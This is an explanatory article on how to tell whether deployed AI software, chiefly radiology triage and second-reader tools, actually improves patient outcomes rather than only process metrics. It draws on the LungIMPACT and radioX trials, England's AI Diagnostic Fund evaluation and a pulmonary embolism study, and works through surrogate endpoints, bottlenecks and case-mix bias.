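# Does a Deployed AI System Improve Outcomes? How to Tell Real Benefit from Better Process Metrics

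## What is an outcome, and what would count as evidence that the AI improved it?

Outcome evaluation of AI studies whether a deployed AI system leaves the people it serves better off. Its methods come mostly from medicine and economics. Much of its evidence comes from medical imaging, where vendors have for more than a decade sold software that analyses X-rays, mammograms and other scans. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) counted 173 such products with European certification as of March 2023.

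A hospital that introduces one of these products can often report within weeks that radiologists read more scans a day, reports go out sooner, and the software flags abnormalities that nobody had flagged. Finding out whether patients live longer or avoid advanced disease takes years, and many things besides the software affect those outcomes.

### From the scan to survival

Health services had to separate good work from good results long before AI. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses a scheme named after the physician Avedis Donabedian. Structural measures describe capacity, such as the ratio of staff to patients. Process metrics describe what staff do, such as the share of people given a mammogram. Outcomes describe what happens to patients, such as the share who die as a result of surgery. Most publicly reported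 measures of health care quality are process metrics. AHRQ warns that outcomes, though they may seem to be the gold standard, have many causes beyond a provider's control.

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome by how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate is an intermediate measure that investigators use in place of an outcome because it is available sooner or is easier to count. For example, a trial may track blood pressure when investigators want to know about strokes. Outside medicine, an outcome is any result that matters in itself to the people served, such as a customer's problem being solved.

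The care of patients with suspected lung cancer in England offers examples of all these measures. A general practitioner sends a patient with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer reads the image and writes a report. If the report raises suspicion, the patient has a CT scan, which shows the chest in far more detail. A specialist clinic then orders any further tests needed to confirm or rule out cancer and to establish its stage, meaning how far it has spread. Treatment follows, and some patients survive. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which reports the randomised trial LungIMPACT, gives both the official timetable and the actual waits. The national pathway calls for the CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In April 2025 the median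 wait was two days for the X-ray report and fifteen days for a chest CT.

Hours from X-ray to report, days from X-ray to CT, and days from X-ray to diagnosis are all process metrics, although investigators often treat the last as a surrogate for survival. The reasoning in the trial's ISRCTN registry entry (2023) is that early diagnosis saves lives, that doctors find nearly three quarters of lung cancers late, at stage 3 or 4, and that quicker test results may bring the diagnosis forward. Stage at diagnosis is a borderline case. It is an outcome because advanced disease is bad in itself, but it is a surrogate when someone cites a shift in stage as proof of lives saved.

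Survival is the final outcome, but the patient's state of mind along the way is an outcome too. Woznitza and colleagues cite research in which patients found the wait between a test and its result particularly worrying, so a quicker report might help even a patient who turns out to be healthy. To claim that benefit, an investigator should ask patients how anxious they were rather than infer it from the reporting time.

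A gain early in the path reaches the patient only if the later steps can use it. With the April 2025 waits, software that eliminated the reporting delay would shorten the roughly seventeen days before the CT by two, and only if the CT department could offer an earlier slot.

Investigators have practical reasons to measure an earlier endpoint than survival. By Woznitza and colleagues' figures, only about six in every thousand chest X-rays that general practitioners request lead to a lung cancer diagnosis, so a study that measures deaths needs a great many X-rays and years of follow-up. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, find the same motive across medicine, where surrogate endpoints make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. These trials leave more doubt about the effect on the outcome itself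 and are less likely to detect harms.

### The three jobs of imaging AI

Imaging software can reorder the reading queue, act as a second reader, or mark suspicious areas for a human reader. Each use would have to help patients in a different way.

Queue software scores each new scan and moves the suspicious ones forward, or alerts a clinician that one is waiting. US device rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, limit this class of product to affecting when a scan is read. It does not point to a spot on the image or remove any scan from the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient can benefit only from an earlier reading, and patients whose scans score low may wait a little longer.

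The second-reader job comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. This finds more cancers but doubles the labour. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews thirteen studies covering about a million examinations and describes several ways to give part of that labour to software. In the most common, the software and one radiologist each judge the mammogram, and a second radiologist settles any disagreement. A less labour-intensive version recalls the woman for further tests if either the software or the radiologist calls the image abnormal. In other schemes, the software's score determines how many people read the image. Some of these clear the lowest-scoring images with no human reading, while the Swedish trial MASAI assigned one radiologist to most mammograms and two to those with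 the highest scores. Sossavi and colleagues call these score-based schemes triage, a word that the US rules apply to reordering the queue. All the schemes aim to find as many cancers with less work, or more cancers with the same work.

Marking software shows the radiologist outlines, heat maps or a score, but the radiologist makes the decision. It can help a patient only when the radiologist would otherwise have missed something that matters or raised a false alarm.

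The eCFR requires makers of marking software to show that clinicians read more accurately with it. Makers of queue software must demonstrate effective triage, for instance by showing that clinicians review the flagged scans sooner. Neither rule requires data on what happened to patients afterwards.

### What would have happened without it

Software improved an outcome if people did better with it than the same people would have done without it over the same period. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) frames this comparison as the question of what would have happened without deployment, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every evaluation method is a way of estimating it.

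Statisticians write this in a compact notation. Let Y₁ equal 1 if a patient would be alive five years after the X-ray in a hospital with the software, and 0 if not. Let Y₀ be the same quantity for the same patient in the same hospital without the software. The effect on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀, and the average treatment effect is

ATE = E(Y₁ − Y₀)

where E stands for the average over everyone in the population. In words, it is the share of patients who would be alive if every X-ray went through the software, minus the share who would be alive if none did. An ATE of 0.002 means two extra survivors per 1,000 patients.

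What an investigator can see is the survival of patients whose scans did go through the software (A = 1) and of other patients whose scans did not (A = 0). The difference between them has two parts:

E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | A = 1) + { E(Y₀ | A = 1) − E(Y₀ | A = 0) }

The vertical bar means "among patients with". The term after the equals sign is the effect of the software on the patients who had it. The term in curly brackets is the gap in survival that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had used the software. That gap usually comes from confounding, which occurs when something, such as age or the wealth of the hospital, affects both who gets the software and who survives.

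A claim like "AI speeds up diagnosis" also leaves open whose diagnosis, compared with what, and over what period. An estimand is the exact effect that a study sets out to measure. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the estimator, which is the statistical method, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. In this framework, an estimand has five components: the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint for each participant, how the difference is summarised, and how the analysis handles events after the start that disturb the comparison. For imaging software, such events include a radiologist switching it off or a vendor updating it halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns a similar list into a test for readers. A claim probably goes further than the study behind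 it if it will not fit into one sentence that names the population, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the human outcome, the counterfactual and the period.

An evaluation can measure the effect of offering the system or the effect of using it. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of offering it, whether or not anyone uses it. *Statistical Methods for Adjusting Estimates of Treatment Effectiveness for Patient Nonadherence* describes it as the effect of treatment assignment rather than of the treatment itself. Suppose radiologists open the software for 600 of every 1,000 scans, and it saves five lives per 1,000 scans where they open it and none where they do not. The intention-to-treat effect is then three lives saved per 1,000 scans. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the software wants that figure, because the hospital's own radiologists will also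 leave it closed some of the time. A developer may care more about the five lives saved per 1,000 scans where the software is opened. Comparing opened with unopened scans is not a reliable way to estimate that effect, because radiologists may open the software mainly for hard cases, which would confound the comparison.

### How a good number can mislead

Higher throughput is the clearest example of a gain that may not improve outcomes. Suppose a hospital reports 100 chest X-rays a day and refers 10 patients for CT, with 10 CT slots a day. After it installs software, its radiologists report 150 X-rays and refer 15 patients a day, but the CT department still scans only 10. If one referred patient in ten has cancer, the department still finds one cancer a day, while the CT waiting list grows by five people a day.

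A secular trend is a change over time that would have happened without the AI system. Say that the share of lung cancers found at a late stage in some region was 70% in 2022, 67% in 2023 and 64% in 2024. Hospitals there switch on the software in January 2025, and the share for that year is 61%. This looks like a gain of six percentage points over the average of the three earlier years, 67%. But the share was already falling by three points a year, so it would have reached 61% without the software if that trend had continued. Wilder and Zhou describe a worse case, in which results after launch are better than the earlier average but worse than the earlier trend predicts, so the system did net harm even though the before-and-after comparison looked favourable. A difference-in-differences comparison with hospitals that never bought the software can give a better estimate of what would have happened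 without it.

Selection effects arise when the cases, users or sites with AI already differed from those without it. Suppose 1,000 patients go to hospitals with the software, 800 of them at low risk and 200 at high risk, and another 1,000 go to hospitals without it, 200 at low risk and 800 at high risk. Five-year survival is 90% for low-risk patients and 50% for high-risk patients at both groups of hospitals, so the software has no effect. The hospitals with the software still have 820 survivors and the others 580. This gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the term in curly brackets in the equation above.

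### Why accuracy on a test set does not settle the question

Developers usually test imaging software on past scans for which they know the right answer. The test yields sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the software flags), specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) and often the AUC, the probability that the software gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

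In 1991 Fryback and Thornbury placed such results near the bottom of a six-level hierarchy for imaging technology, which Antonissen and colleagues adapted for AI. From lowest to highest, the levels are technical performance, diagnostic accuracy, changes in the radiologist's judgement, changes in treatment, patient outcomes, and costs and benefits to society. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* stresses that each level is necessary for the next but does not guarantee it. Of the 173 products, 34% had no peer-reviewed evidence, 35% had evidence only up to diagnostic accuracy, and 31% had at least one study on a higher level.

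A better test result may not lead to better outcomes, and one reason is that the test set may not resemble ordinary work. In reader studies, radiologists read a prepared set of images that often contains far more cancers than normal screening does. The European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* reports that AI reached a pooled AUC of 0.87 on mammograms in these studies, against 0.81 for humans. But AI performed about as well as the humans when it was compared with the original readings of consecutive screening patients.

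Accurate output may also leave care unchanged. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, describes a Swedish skin-imaging app with an AUC of 0.96 for melanoma. Doctors put every suspicious mark through the standard work-up anyway, so the study could not isolate any effect on patients' care. The rest of the service may also be unable to respond to accurate output. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* records that the chest X-ray software in LungIMPACT had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests. The trial still found no earlier diagnosis.

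### What randomisation can fix

In principle, randomisation removes selection effects and secular trends from the comparison. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the software analyses each patient's scan. Age, illness and everything else that affects survival are then balanced across the two groups, apart from chance differences. The term in curly brackets is therefore zero on average, so the difference in survival estimates the average treatment effect. Both groups are also followed over the same months, so a secular trend affects them equally.

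*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists problems that can arise in randomised trials, such as control groups that use AI without permission, models that change during the study, participants who drop out, and uneven compliance with instructions. Wilder and Zhou add that software often acts on a whole service at once. Moving one scan up a queue moves another down, so if patients were randomised individually, the software would affect the control group too. Investigators may therefore have to randomise hospitals or other groups instead.

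Randomisation does not fix a poor measure. If the invented hospital with ten CT slots tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to run its software, and counted reports, it would get a sound estimate of a 50% gain in reports but learn nothing about whether its patients fared better. *Principles and Guidelines* calls such a result "a credible answer to the wrong question". Wilder and Zhou observe that investigators often choose a measure because a digital platform already records it. They want investigators to cite the evidence linking such a measure to people's welfare and, where that evidence is weak, to consider paying to collect further outcomes.

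## Does doing the work faster, or doing more of it, help the people served?

Doing a step faster helps patients only if later steps can use the time saved, and doing more of it helps only if the additional people needed the service and the quality held up. Researchers in England and the United States have traced both kinds of gain through later steps of care to see whether patients benefited.

### Why a faster step may not shorten the wait

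Imagine a hospital with England's April 2025 waits, two days for the X-ray report and fifteen for a chest CT, where ten patients a day need a CT and the scanner handles exactly ten a day. At any moment 20 of these patients are waiting for a report and 150 for a scan. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, gives the average time people spend in such a system:

average time = people in the system ÷ people leaving per day

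With 170 patients waiting between X-ray and CT and a scanner that handles ten a day, the path from X-ray to CT takes 170 ÷ 10 = 17 days. Now suppose AI cuts the wait for a report from two days to one. Ten patients move from the reporting queue to the CT queue, leaving 10 waiting for a report and 160 for a scan. The total is still 170 and the scanner still handles ten a day, so the path still takes 17 days. Patients wait one day less for the report and one day more for the scan.

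The scanner in this example is the bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits how fast patients move through the whole path. If the scanner had free slots, and the fifteen days came from something like slow booking letters, the patient would get the full day back.

When the next step happens on a fixed schedule, faster results help only some patients. Suppose a specialist meeting reviews new cases once a week, and results now arrive 13 hours sooner. A patient reaches an earlier meeting only if the result would otherwise have missed the cut-off by less than 13 hours. A week has 168 hours, so that is about one patient in thirteen. Those patients have their cases reviewed a week earlier, while the rest see no change in their review date.

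Queue software adds no reading capacity, so reordering is worthwhile only if the patients moved forward gain more from an earlier report than the others lose from a later one.

### LungIMPACT: thirteen hours on a 44-day path

Woznitza and colleagues tested this kind of queue reordering in the LungIMPACT trial, which ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five NHS trusts, which run hospitals in England. The trial covered chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and used Qure.ai's qXR software, which looks for 29 types of abnormality.

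The software analysed every X-ray in both arms of the trial, so the person writing the report could always see its marks. The investigators randomly assigned each weekday to prioritisation or no prioritisation. On prioritisation days, the software also sent an alert to the reading list for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. Randomising whole days evened out differences in staffing and capacity between the arms.

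The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, 558 of whom turned out to have lung cancer. The table gives the median time from the X-ray to each later step. The ratio compares geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very long waits than ordinary averages are. A ratio below 1 favours prioritisation.

| Time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
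|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

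Only the report came significantly sooner. Stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either (P = 0.34), so the trial provides no evidence that prioritisation helped catch cancers at an earlier stage.

The size of the saving goes a long way to explain this. The median report came 12.9 hours sooner, or 0.54 of a day, which is about 1% of a 44-day path. Even an instant report would have removed only 47 hours, or 4% of the 46 days that patients waited without prioritisation. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a cut of ten days, nearly twenty times what the reporting step saved. (The 12.9 hours is the fall in the median for all X-rays. Those that the software flagged may have gained more.)

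A ten-day cut was therefore possible only if the early report led to something else, such as a CT while the patient was still in the building, and that rarely happened. In the trial, 88 X-rays led to a same-day CT on prioritisation days and 84 on the other days. The numbers that led to a CT within the 72 hours allowed by the national pathway were 241 and 236. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* quotes Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, as saying that the time is taken up by telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialist meeting.

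The wait for a CT looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis in the table because the 53 days include every later CT a patient had for any reason, such as an unrelated emergency visit months afterwards, while the 44 and 46 days cover only the patients with lung cancer. The unrelated scans could have diluted a real effect on the relevant ones, so the investigators repeated the comparison for scans within 14 days, and again for X-rays whose report carried a code requesting a CT. They found no difference in either.

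The trial leaves little room for a benefit in the time to CT, where the interval runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer. The interval for the time to diagnosis is wider, from 17% shorter to 16% longer, because only 558 patients had cancer. Those data are compatible with a saving of about a week, although nothing in the earlier steps suggests where that week would have come from.

The trial also doesn't show whether a hospital should use the software at all, since both arms had it. The software might still help by catching cancers that readers would miss. In an unplanned analysis of patients with cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the human report marked the X-ray as abnormal, and 106 days for the 53 patients whose X-rays only the software flagged. That 68-day gap is far larger than anything a reordered queue could save, but it is weak evidence that acting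 on those flags would have helped. Cancers that readers overlook may be fainter and harder to confirm, and the software also raised thousands of false alarms.

### An encouraging interim result

A preliminary analysis of the same trial had more favourable results. Carey reported from a 2024 radiology conference, in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, that the median time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, across 2,750 scans. At the conference, Woznitza described the difference as a significant 27% reduction. The medians differ by 16%, so the 27% probably came from another summary of the waits, such as a ratio of geometric means. Time to diagnosis did not differ significantly among the 191 patients known to have cancer at that point.

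In the final analysis, with 13,347 scans, the difference in time to CT had disappeared. Woznitza and colleagues also found no significant difference in any single quarter of the trial or at any single site, so the software is unlikely to have helped at first and then stopped helping. Incomplete follow-up may partly explain the interim result. An interim analysis can count only the scans that have already taken place, so it leaves out the patients who wait longest. The interim medians were around 30 days and the final median was 53, which fits this explanation. A hospital that bought the software because of the conference result would have been misled, even though that result came from a randomised comparison.

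### The trial in which faster reporting halved the wait

The investigators had good reason to hope for a knock-on effect, because several of them had seen one before. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, a randomised trial without AI that covered 8,682 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners at one London hospital in 2017 and 2018. In half-day sessions chosen at random, a specially trained radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left the department. In the other sessions, radiographers reported within 24 hours. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it (P = 0.03).

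Reporting speed alone cannot account for the 31-day gap in radioX, because the standard reports already took a median of only one hour, against zero for the immediate ones. The more important difference was that every patient in the immediate arm with a suspicious X-ray was offered a same-day CT. Fifteen of the trial's 49 patients with cancer had a same-day scan. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, the prioritised reports took a median of 34 hours, by which time the patient had usually gone home and joined the ordinary queue for an appointment.

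The two trials therefore tested different changes. RadioX changed what happened after the report, while LungIMPACT deliberately did not, allowing immediate review under local procedures in both arms. Patients in the radioX control group had their reports within about an hour but still waited 63 days for a diagnosis. That was longer than either group waited in LungIMPACT, although the hospitals and years were different.

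RadioX is also a small trial, with 27 cancers in one arm and 22 in the other. The waits overlapped widely, and the middle half of patients waited 19 to 70 days with immediate reporting and 29 to 78 days without it. The true reduction could be much less than 31 days. A neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median wait of 63 days, which gives the result some support, but that median is based on 11 cancers.

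Two before-and-after studies of chest X-ray AI, reviewed by Woznitza and colleagues, introduced the software together with a new pathway. In a Scottish service, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through the pathway. At an English trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 alongside an extensive redesign. Neither result can be credited to the software alone. A manager may be right to buy the software and the redesign together, but an evaluator should then test the combination, ideally against the same redesign without AI.

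### England's AI Diagnostic Fund

While LungIMPACT was under way, the NHS was buying such tools on a large scale. In June 2023 NHS England announced the AI Diagnostic Fund, which put £21 million into AI for chest X-rays and chest CT at 66 trusts. In June 2026 the government announced another £20 million to extend the X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029.

The announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* leads with the claim that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". This compares an average for one group of scans with a figure for another. LBC, a British broadcaster, reported that the data came from 25 trusts. NHS England's figures allow a fairer comparison. *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG in Civil Service World, reports that turnaround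 fell from about eight days to four for abnormal X-rays, and from five days to four for all X-rays.

The overall gain is thus one day, but patients with normal X-rays may not have shared in it. If the figures are averages and a third of X-rays are abnormal, normal X-rays must have taken 3.5 days before the software arrived, since (8 + 3.5 + 3.5) ÷ 3 gives the overall average of five. They now take four, so patients with normal X-rays wait half a day longer. If only one X-ray in ten is abnormal, the wait for normal ones has fallen from about 4.7 days to four, and both groups wait less on average. Patients with normal X-rays wait longer than before only if more than one X-ray in four is abnormal.

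The announcement also says the tools gave more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. That figure appears to count everyone whose X-ray went through the software, whether or not it shortened their wait. In the same announcement, Michelle Mitchell, chief executive of Cancer Research UK, cautions that AI can speed up diagnosis only with enough staff and capacity and well-designed pathways.

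The National Institute for Health and Care Research funded an independent evaluation by researchers at University College London, the University of Cambridge and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first phase, which covered the start of the programme. By November 2024, only 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. NHS England had required every trust to submit data on a standard template of expected benefits, starting with a baseline from before deployment. Eight of the eleven regional networks had done so, and the evaluators found gaps and inconsistencies in their data.

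The second phase looked at results. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), three of the evaluators report that the process worked roughly as intended. Where they could measure it, the software prioritised about 90% of the images that raised high suspicion of cancer, and hospitals were more likely to report suspected cancers within 24 hours than less urgent images. More people went on to follow-up at some trusts, but fewer did at others. The evaluators could not be sure why, but suggest existing backlogs, local safeguards against AI errors and differences in resources. Results were better at trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity, as the bottleneck argument predicts.

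Their economic analysis measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Costs were lower and health was slightly better than in the period just before deployment, which an economist would call cost-effective. But the health gain was negligible, the comparison was with an earlier period rather than with similar trusts, and the trusts' retrospective records of implementation costs had notable gaps.

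Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was most surprised that many trusts were so poorly able to monitor the tools' effect, and that this did not seem to have influenced which sites received funding. Once every trust has the software, it will be much harder to reconstruct the missing baseline.

The evaluation and LungIMPACT both found that the software can bring suspicious X-rays to a reader sooner, but that this has so far made little measurable difference to patients' health. The government's case for expansion rests on the first finding. LungIMPACT is direct evidence against paying for queue reordering in this setting, and Woznitza and colleagues recommend leaving it out. LungIMPACT did not test the same tools as a "second pair of eyes", the use that the announcement emphasises, so it is not evidence against that use.

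### More scans, the same mortality?

Faster work often shows up in the records as more work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) study software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that can kill quickly if untreated. They followed 117,063 CT scans for suspected embolism at eight sites of a large American health system, which switched the software on between August 2019 and July 2022. They report that the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while diagnostic speed was stable and mortality did not change. They suggest that AI improved the workflow without compromising outcomes.

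The rise in volume is real, but it has several possible causes. The number of radiologists signing these scans fell from 309 before the software to 187 after, so fewer people shared the work. Demand had also been growing for years, from about 300 scans a month across the sites in 2013 to 900 in 2020, and it reached 1,200 to 1,600 between late 2020 and 2022. The 16% growth in volume that the paper cites understates how fast monthly demand rose, because it compares total scans before and after the software, and the period before was much longer. The paper lists changes in the workforce and existing trends as alternative explanations. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's work, so a doubling of this one type is weak evidence of how much each radiologist gets done.

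There is little sign that the software sped up reading. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so reordering the queue could seldom have helped. The time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis, which includes the wait for the scanner, rose from 3.57 hours to 3.72.

Mortality was less steady than the summary suggests. Among patients scanned before the software arrived, 4.34% died within 30 days, compared with 5.13% of those scanned afterwards. That is an increase of 0.79 percentage points, or nearly eight more deaths per 1,000 patients. The standard error is 0.15 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 1.1 points. The increase was 0.67 points at 90 days, and there was no clear difference at one year (11.71% before, 11.84% after).

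None of this shows that the software harmed anyone, because the two periods differed in other ways. The years with the software included the Covid-19 pandemic. The patients were also different, with emergency departments ordering 56% of the scans in the first period and 75% in the second.

### How a changing mix of patients can hide harm or benefit

Case mix is the make-up of the patients a service treats, by age, severity, route of arrival and anything else that affects their outcomes. When case mix changes, the overall death rate can change even if care stays the same for every type of patient.

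The shift towards emergency scans shows how much this can matter. The table combines the real shares, 56% and 75%, with three invented pairs of 30-day death rates, each of which reproduces the real starting rate of about 4.3%. It treats shares of scans as shares of patients. The last column gives the death rate that the change in mix alone would produce.

| Invented death rate, emergency patients | Invented death rate, other patients | Overall rate before | Overall rate after, if care is unchanged |
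|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The actual death rate afterwards was 5.1%. The new mix of patients explains the whole rise if emergency patients are about three times as likely to die as the others, as in the top row, and none of it if the two groups face the same risk. In the bottom row, where the other patients are sicker, perhaps because many of them are already in a hospital bed, the death rate should have fallen to 3.8%. The increase after accounting for the mix would then be about 1.4 points rather than 0.8. A change in the mix can also hide a benefit, such as an improvement of 0.8 points if the top row were true and the overall rate had stayed at 4.4%.

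A service that works faster may start to accept people it used to turn away, which can change its outcome rate even if care stays the same. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a year and 50 of them die within 30 days, a rate of 5%. Faster reading encourages doctors to order 1,500 scans, and the extra 500 go to low-risk patients, of whom 1% would die anyway. If care is unchanged, there should be 55 deaths, a rate of 3.7%. A steady 5% rate would mean 75 deaths, 20 more than expected. In the embolism study, the share of scans on which radiologists found a clot barely changed, from 10.11% to 10.25%, which is some evidence that doctors had not begun to scan people at much lower risk.

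Evaluators usually address this by comparing similar patients. They can report deaths separately for emergency and other patients, or apply each period's death rates to one fixed mix of patients. Either method corrects only for characteristics that the hospital has recorded. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 60 of these, from blood pressure to recent surgery, and 37 categories of existing illness. They plan to use these data, and the different dates on which sites adopted the software, to estimate its effect on deaths and other outcomes. Until they do, the embolism figures cannot support a claim of either safety or harm.

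### When greater capacity is itself a gain

Extra capacity can itself be a benefit, most clearly where people are going without a service. If a shortage of radiologists leaves X-rays unread for weeks, and AI lets the same staff read them all, patients get reports they would not otherwise have had. The right measure is then the number of people who received a service they needed and would otherwise have missed or waited much longer for. Scans per radiologist is a poor substitute, because it also rises when a radiologist leaves and the others take on the work.

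Spare capacity can also be useful if demand grows. Sherlaw-Johnson points out that a trust that already reports its X-rays quickly may see little benefit from the software now, but that the software might protect it if demand rises later. This is plausible but still a forecast. A trust could check it by tracking whether its waits hold steady as referrals increase.

Doing the same work for less money is also a gain if patients fare no worse, because the hospital can spend the savings on other care. An evaluator should decide in advance how large a deterioration would be unacceptable, then collect enough data to rule out one that large. A small study that finds no significant difference does not rule it out.

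Freed time helps patients most when a hospital uses it at the step that is delaying their care. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that an AI flag should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a prepared set of further tests. This plan would use the software to provide the same-day CT that radioX offered. It would also need scanner slots and staff available at short notice, and LungIMPACT did not test it.

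## Which intermediate measures can stand in for outcomes?

Deaths are as hard to study in breast screening as they were in LungIMPACT, because more than 99 in 100 women screened do not have breast cancer. Investigators testing AI in breast screening therefore rely on surrogates, such as the number of cancers radiologists find at screening or the number diagnosed before the next screen. Some of these surrogates can improve without any reduction in deaths.

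### When a surrogate is valid

Women whose breast cancer has spread are more likely to die of it than women with small tumours, so stage at diagnosis predicts death. That alone does not make stage a good surrogate, because a screening method might change the stage at which doctors find cancers without changing who dies. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. Applied to screening and late-stage cancer, they are:

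1. Screening changes the number of late-stage cancers.
2. Screening changes the number of deaths.
3. Women with late-stage cancer are more likely to die of it.
4. Among women whose cancers are at the same stage, those who had screening and those who did not are equally likely to die.

The fourth criterion is the demanding one. It means that the whole effect of screening on deaths runs through stage.

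Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) explain in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* that investigators seldom use these criteria. Checking the second criterion requires a trial that counts deaths, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Checking the fourth requires comparing women at the same stage in the two arms of a trial. Randomisation makes the whole arms alike but not these subgroups, because the early-stage group in the screening arm includes women with slow-growing tumours that would have gone unnoticed in the other arm.

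Sasieni and colleagues recommend asking how the surrogate is supposed to cause the benefit, then testing each link. Their simulations assume that 40% of women with advanced breast cancer die of it, compared with 10% of women with early cancer, and that early cancers are twice as common. If 500 of 100,000 women would have advanced cancer and 1,000 would have early cancer, 200 + 100 = 300 die. If better screening catches 75 of the advanced cancers early, and those women have the same prognosis as others with early cancer, deaths fall by 75 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 22.5. A 15% cut in advanced cancer therefore cuts deaths by 7.5%. If the 75 tumours are just as lethal when found early, advanced cancer still falls by 15%, but 300 women still die.

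A liver cancer trial in Qidong, China, came close to that result. According to *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025), repeated screening cut late-stage cancers by 46%, but the death rate did not change (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.29). Liver cancer kills most patients even when it is found early. Sasieni and colleagues assume that it kills 95% of patients with advanced cancer and 85% of those with early cancer, in which case a 46% cut in advanced cancer would reduce deaths by only about 3%.

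A surrogate that worked in past trials can also fail in a new one. Sasieni and colleagues imagine several trials of the same test in which deaths fall in proportion to the share of invited people who attend, so attendance predicts the benefit almost perfectly. In the next trial attendance is excellent, but the health service takes months to follow up positive results, so nobody is diagnosed before symptoms appear and no lives are saved. This is the bottleneck problem again, and past correlations don't reveal it.

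### Why finding more cancer need not save lives

Without screening, a woman would notice a lump at 60 and die of the cancer at 64. If screening finds the tumour when she is 57, but treatment works no better then than at 60, she still dies at 64, having spent three more years as a cancer patient. Her survival after diagnosis has risen from four years to seven, so she now counts as a five-year survivor. The extra three years are lead time, the interval by which screening brings a diagnosis forward.

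Length bias arises because screening is more likely to catch slow-growing tumours. Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing tumours become detectable each year, and the fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. On any day, a screen could find 100 fast and 400 slow tumours. Four in five are slow, although slow tumours are only half of new tumours. Women with screen-detected cancer will therefore live longer on average than women who found a lump themselves, even if screening helps nobody.

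Some tumours would never cause harm, and detecting one is called overdiagnosis. Suppose ordinary screening finds 100 cancers, 10 of them fatal, and a more sensitive method finds the same 100 plus 25 harmless ones. The detection rate rises by a quarter and the share of diagnosed patients who die falls from 10% to 8%, but ten patients still die and 25 others are treated unnecessarily.

An evaluator can avoid all three problems by counting deaths among everyone randomised, whether or not they were ever diagnosed. In each example, that count is the same with and without the better screening.

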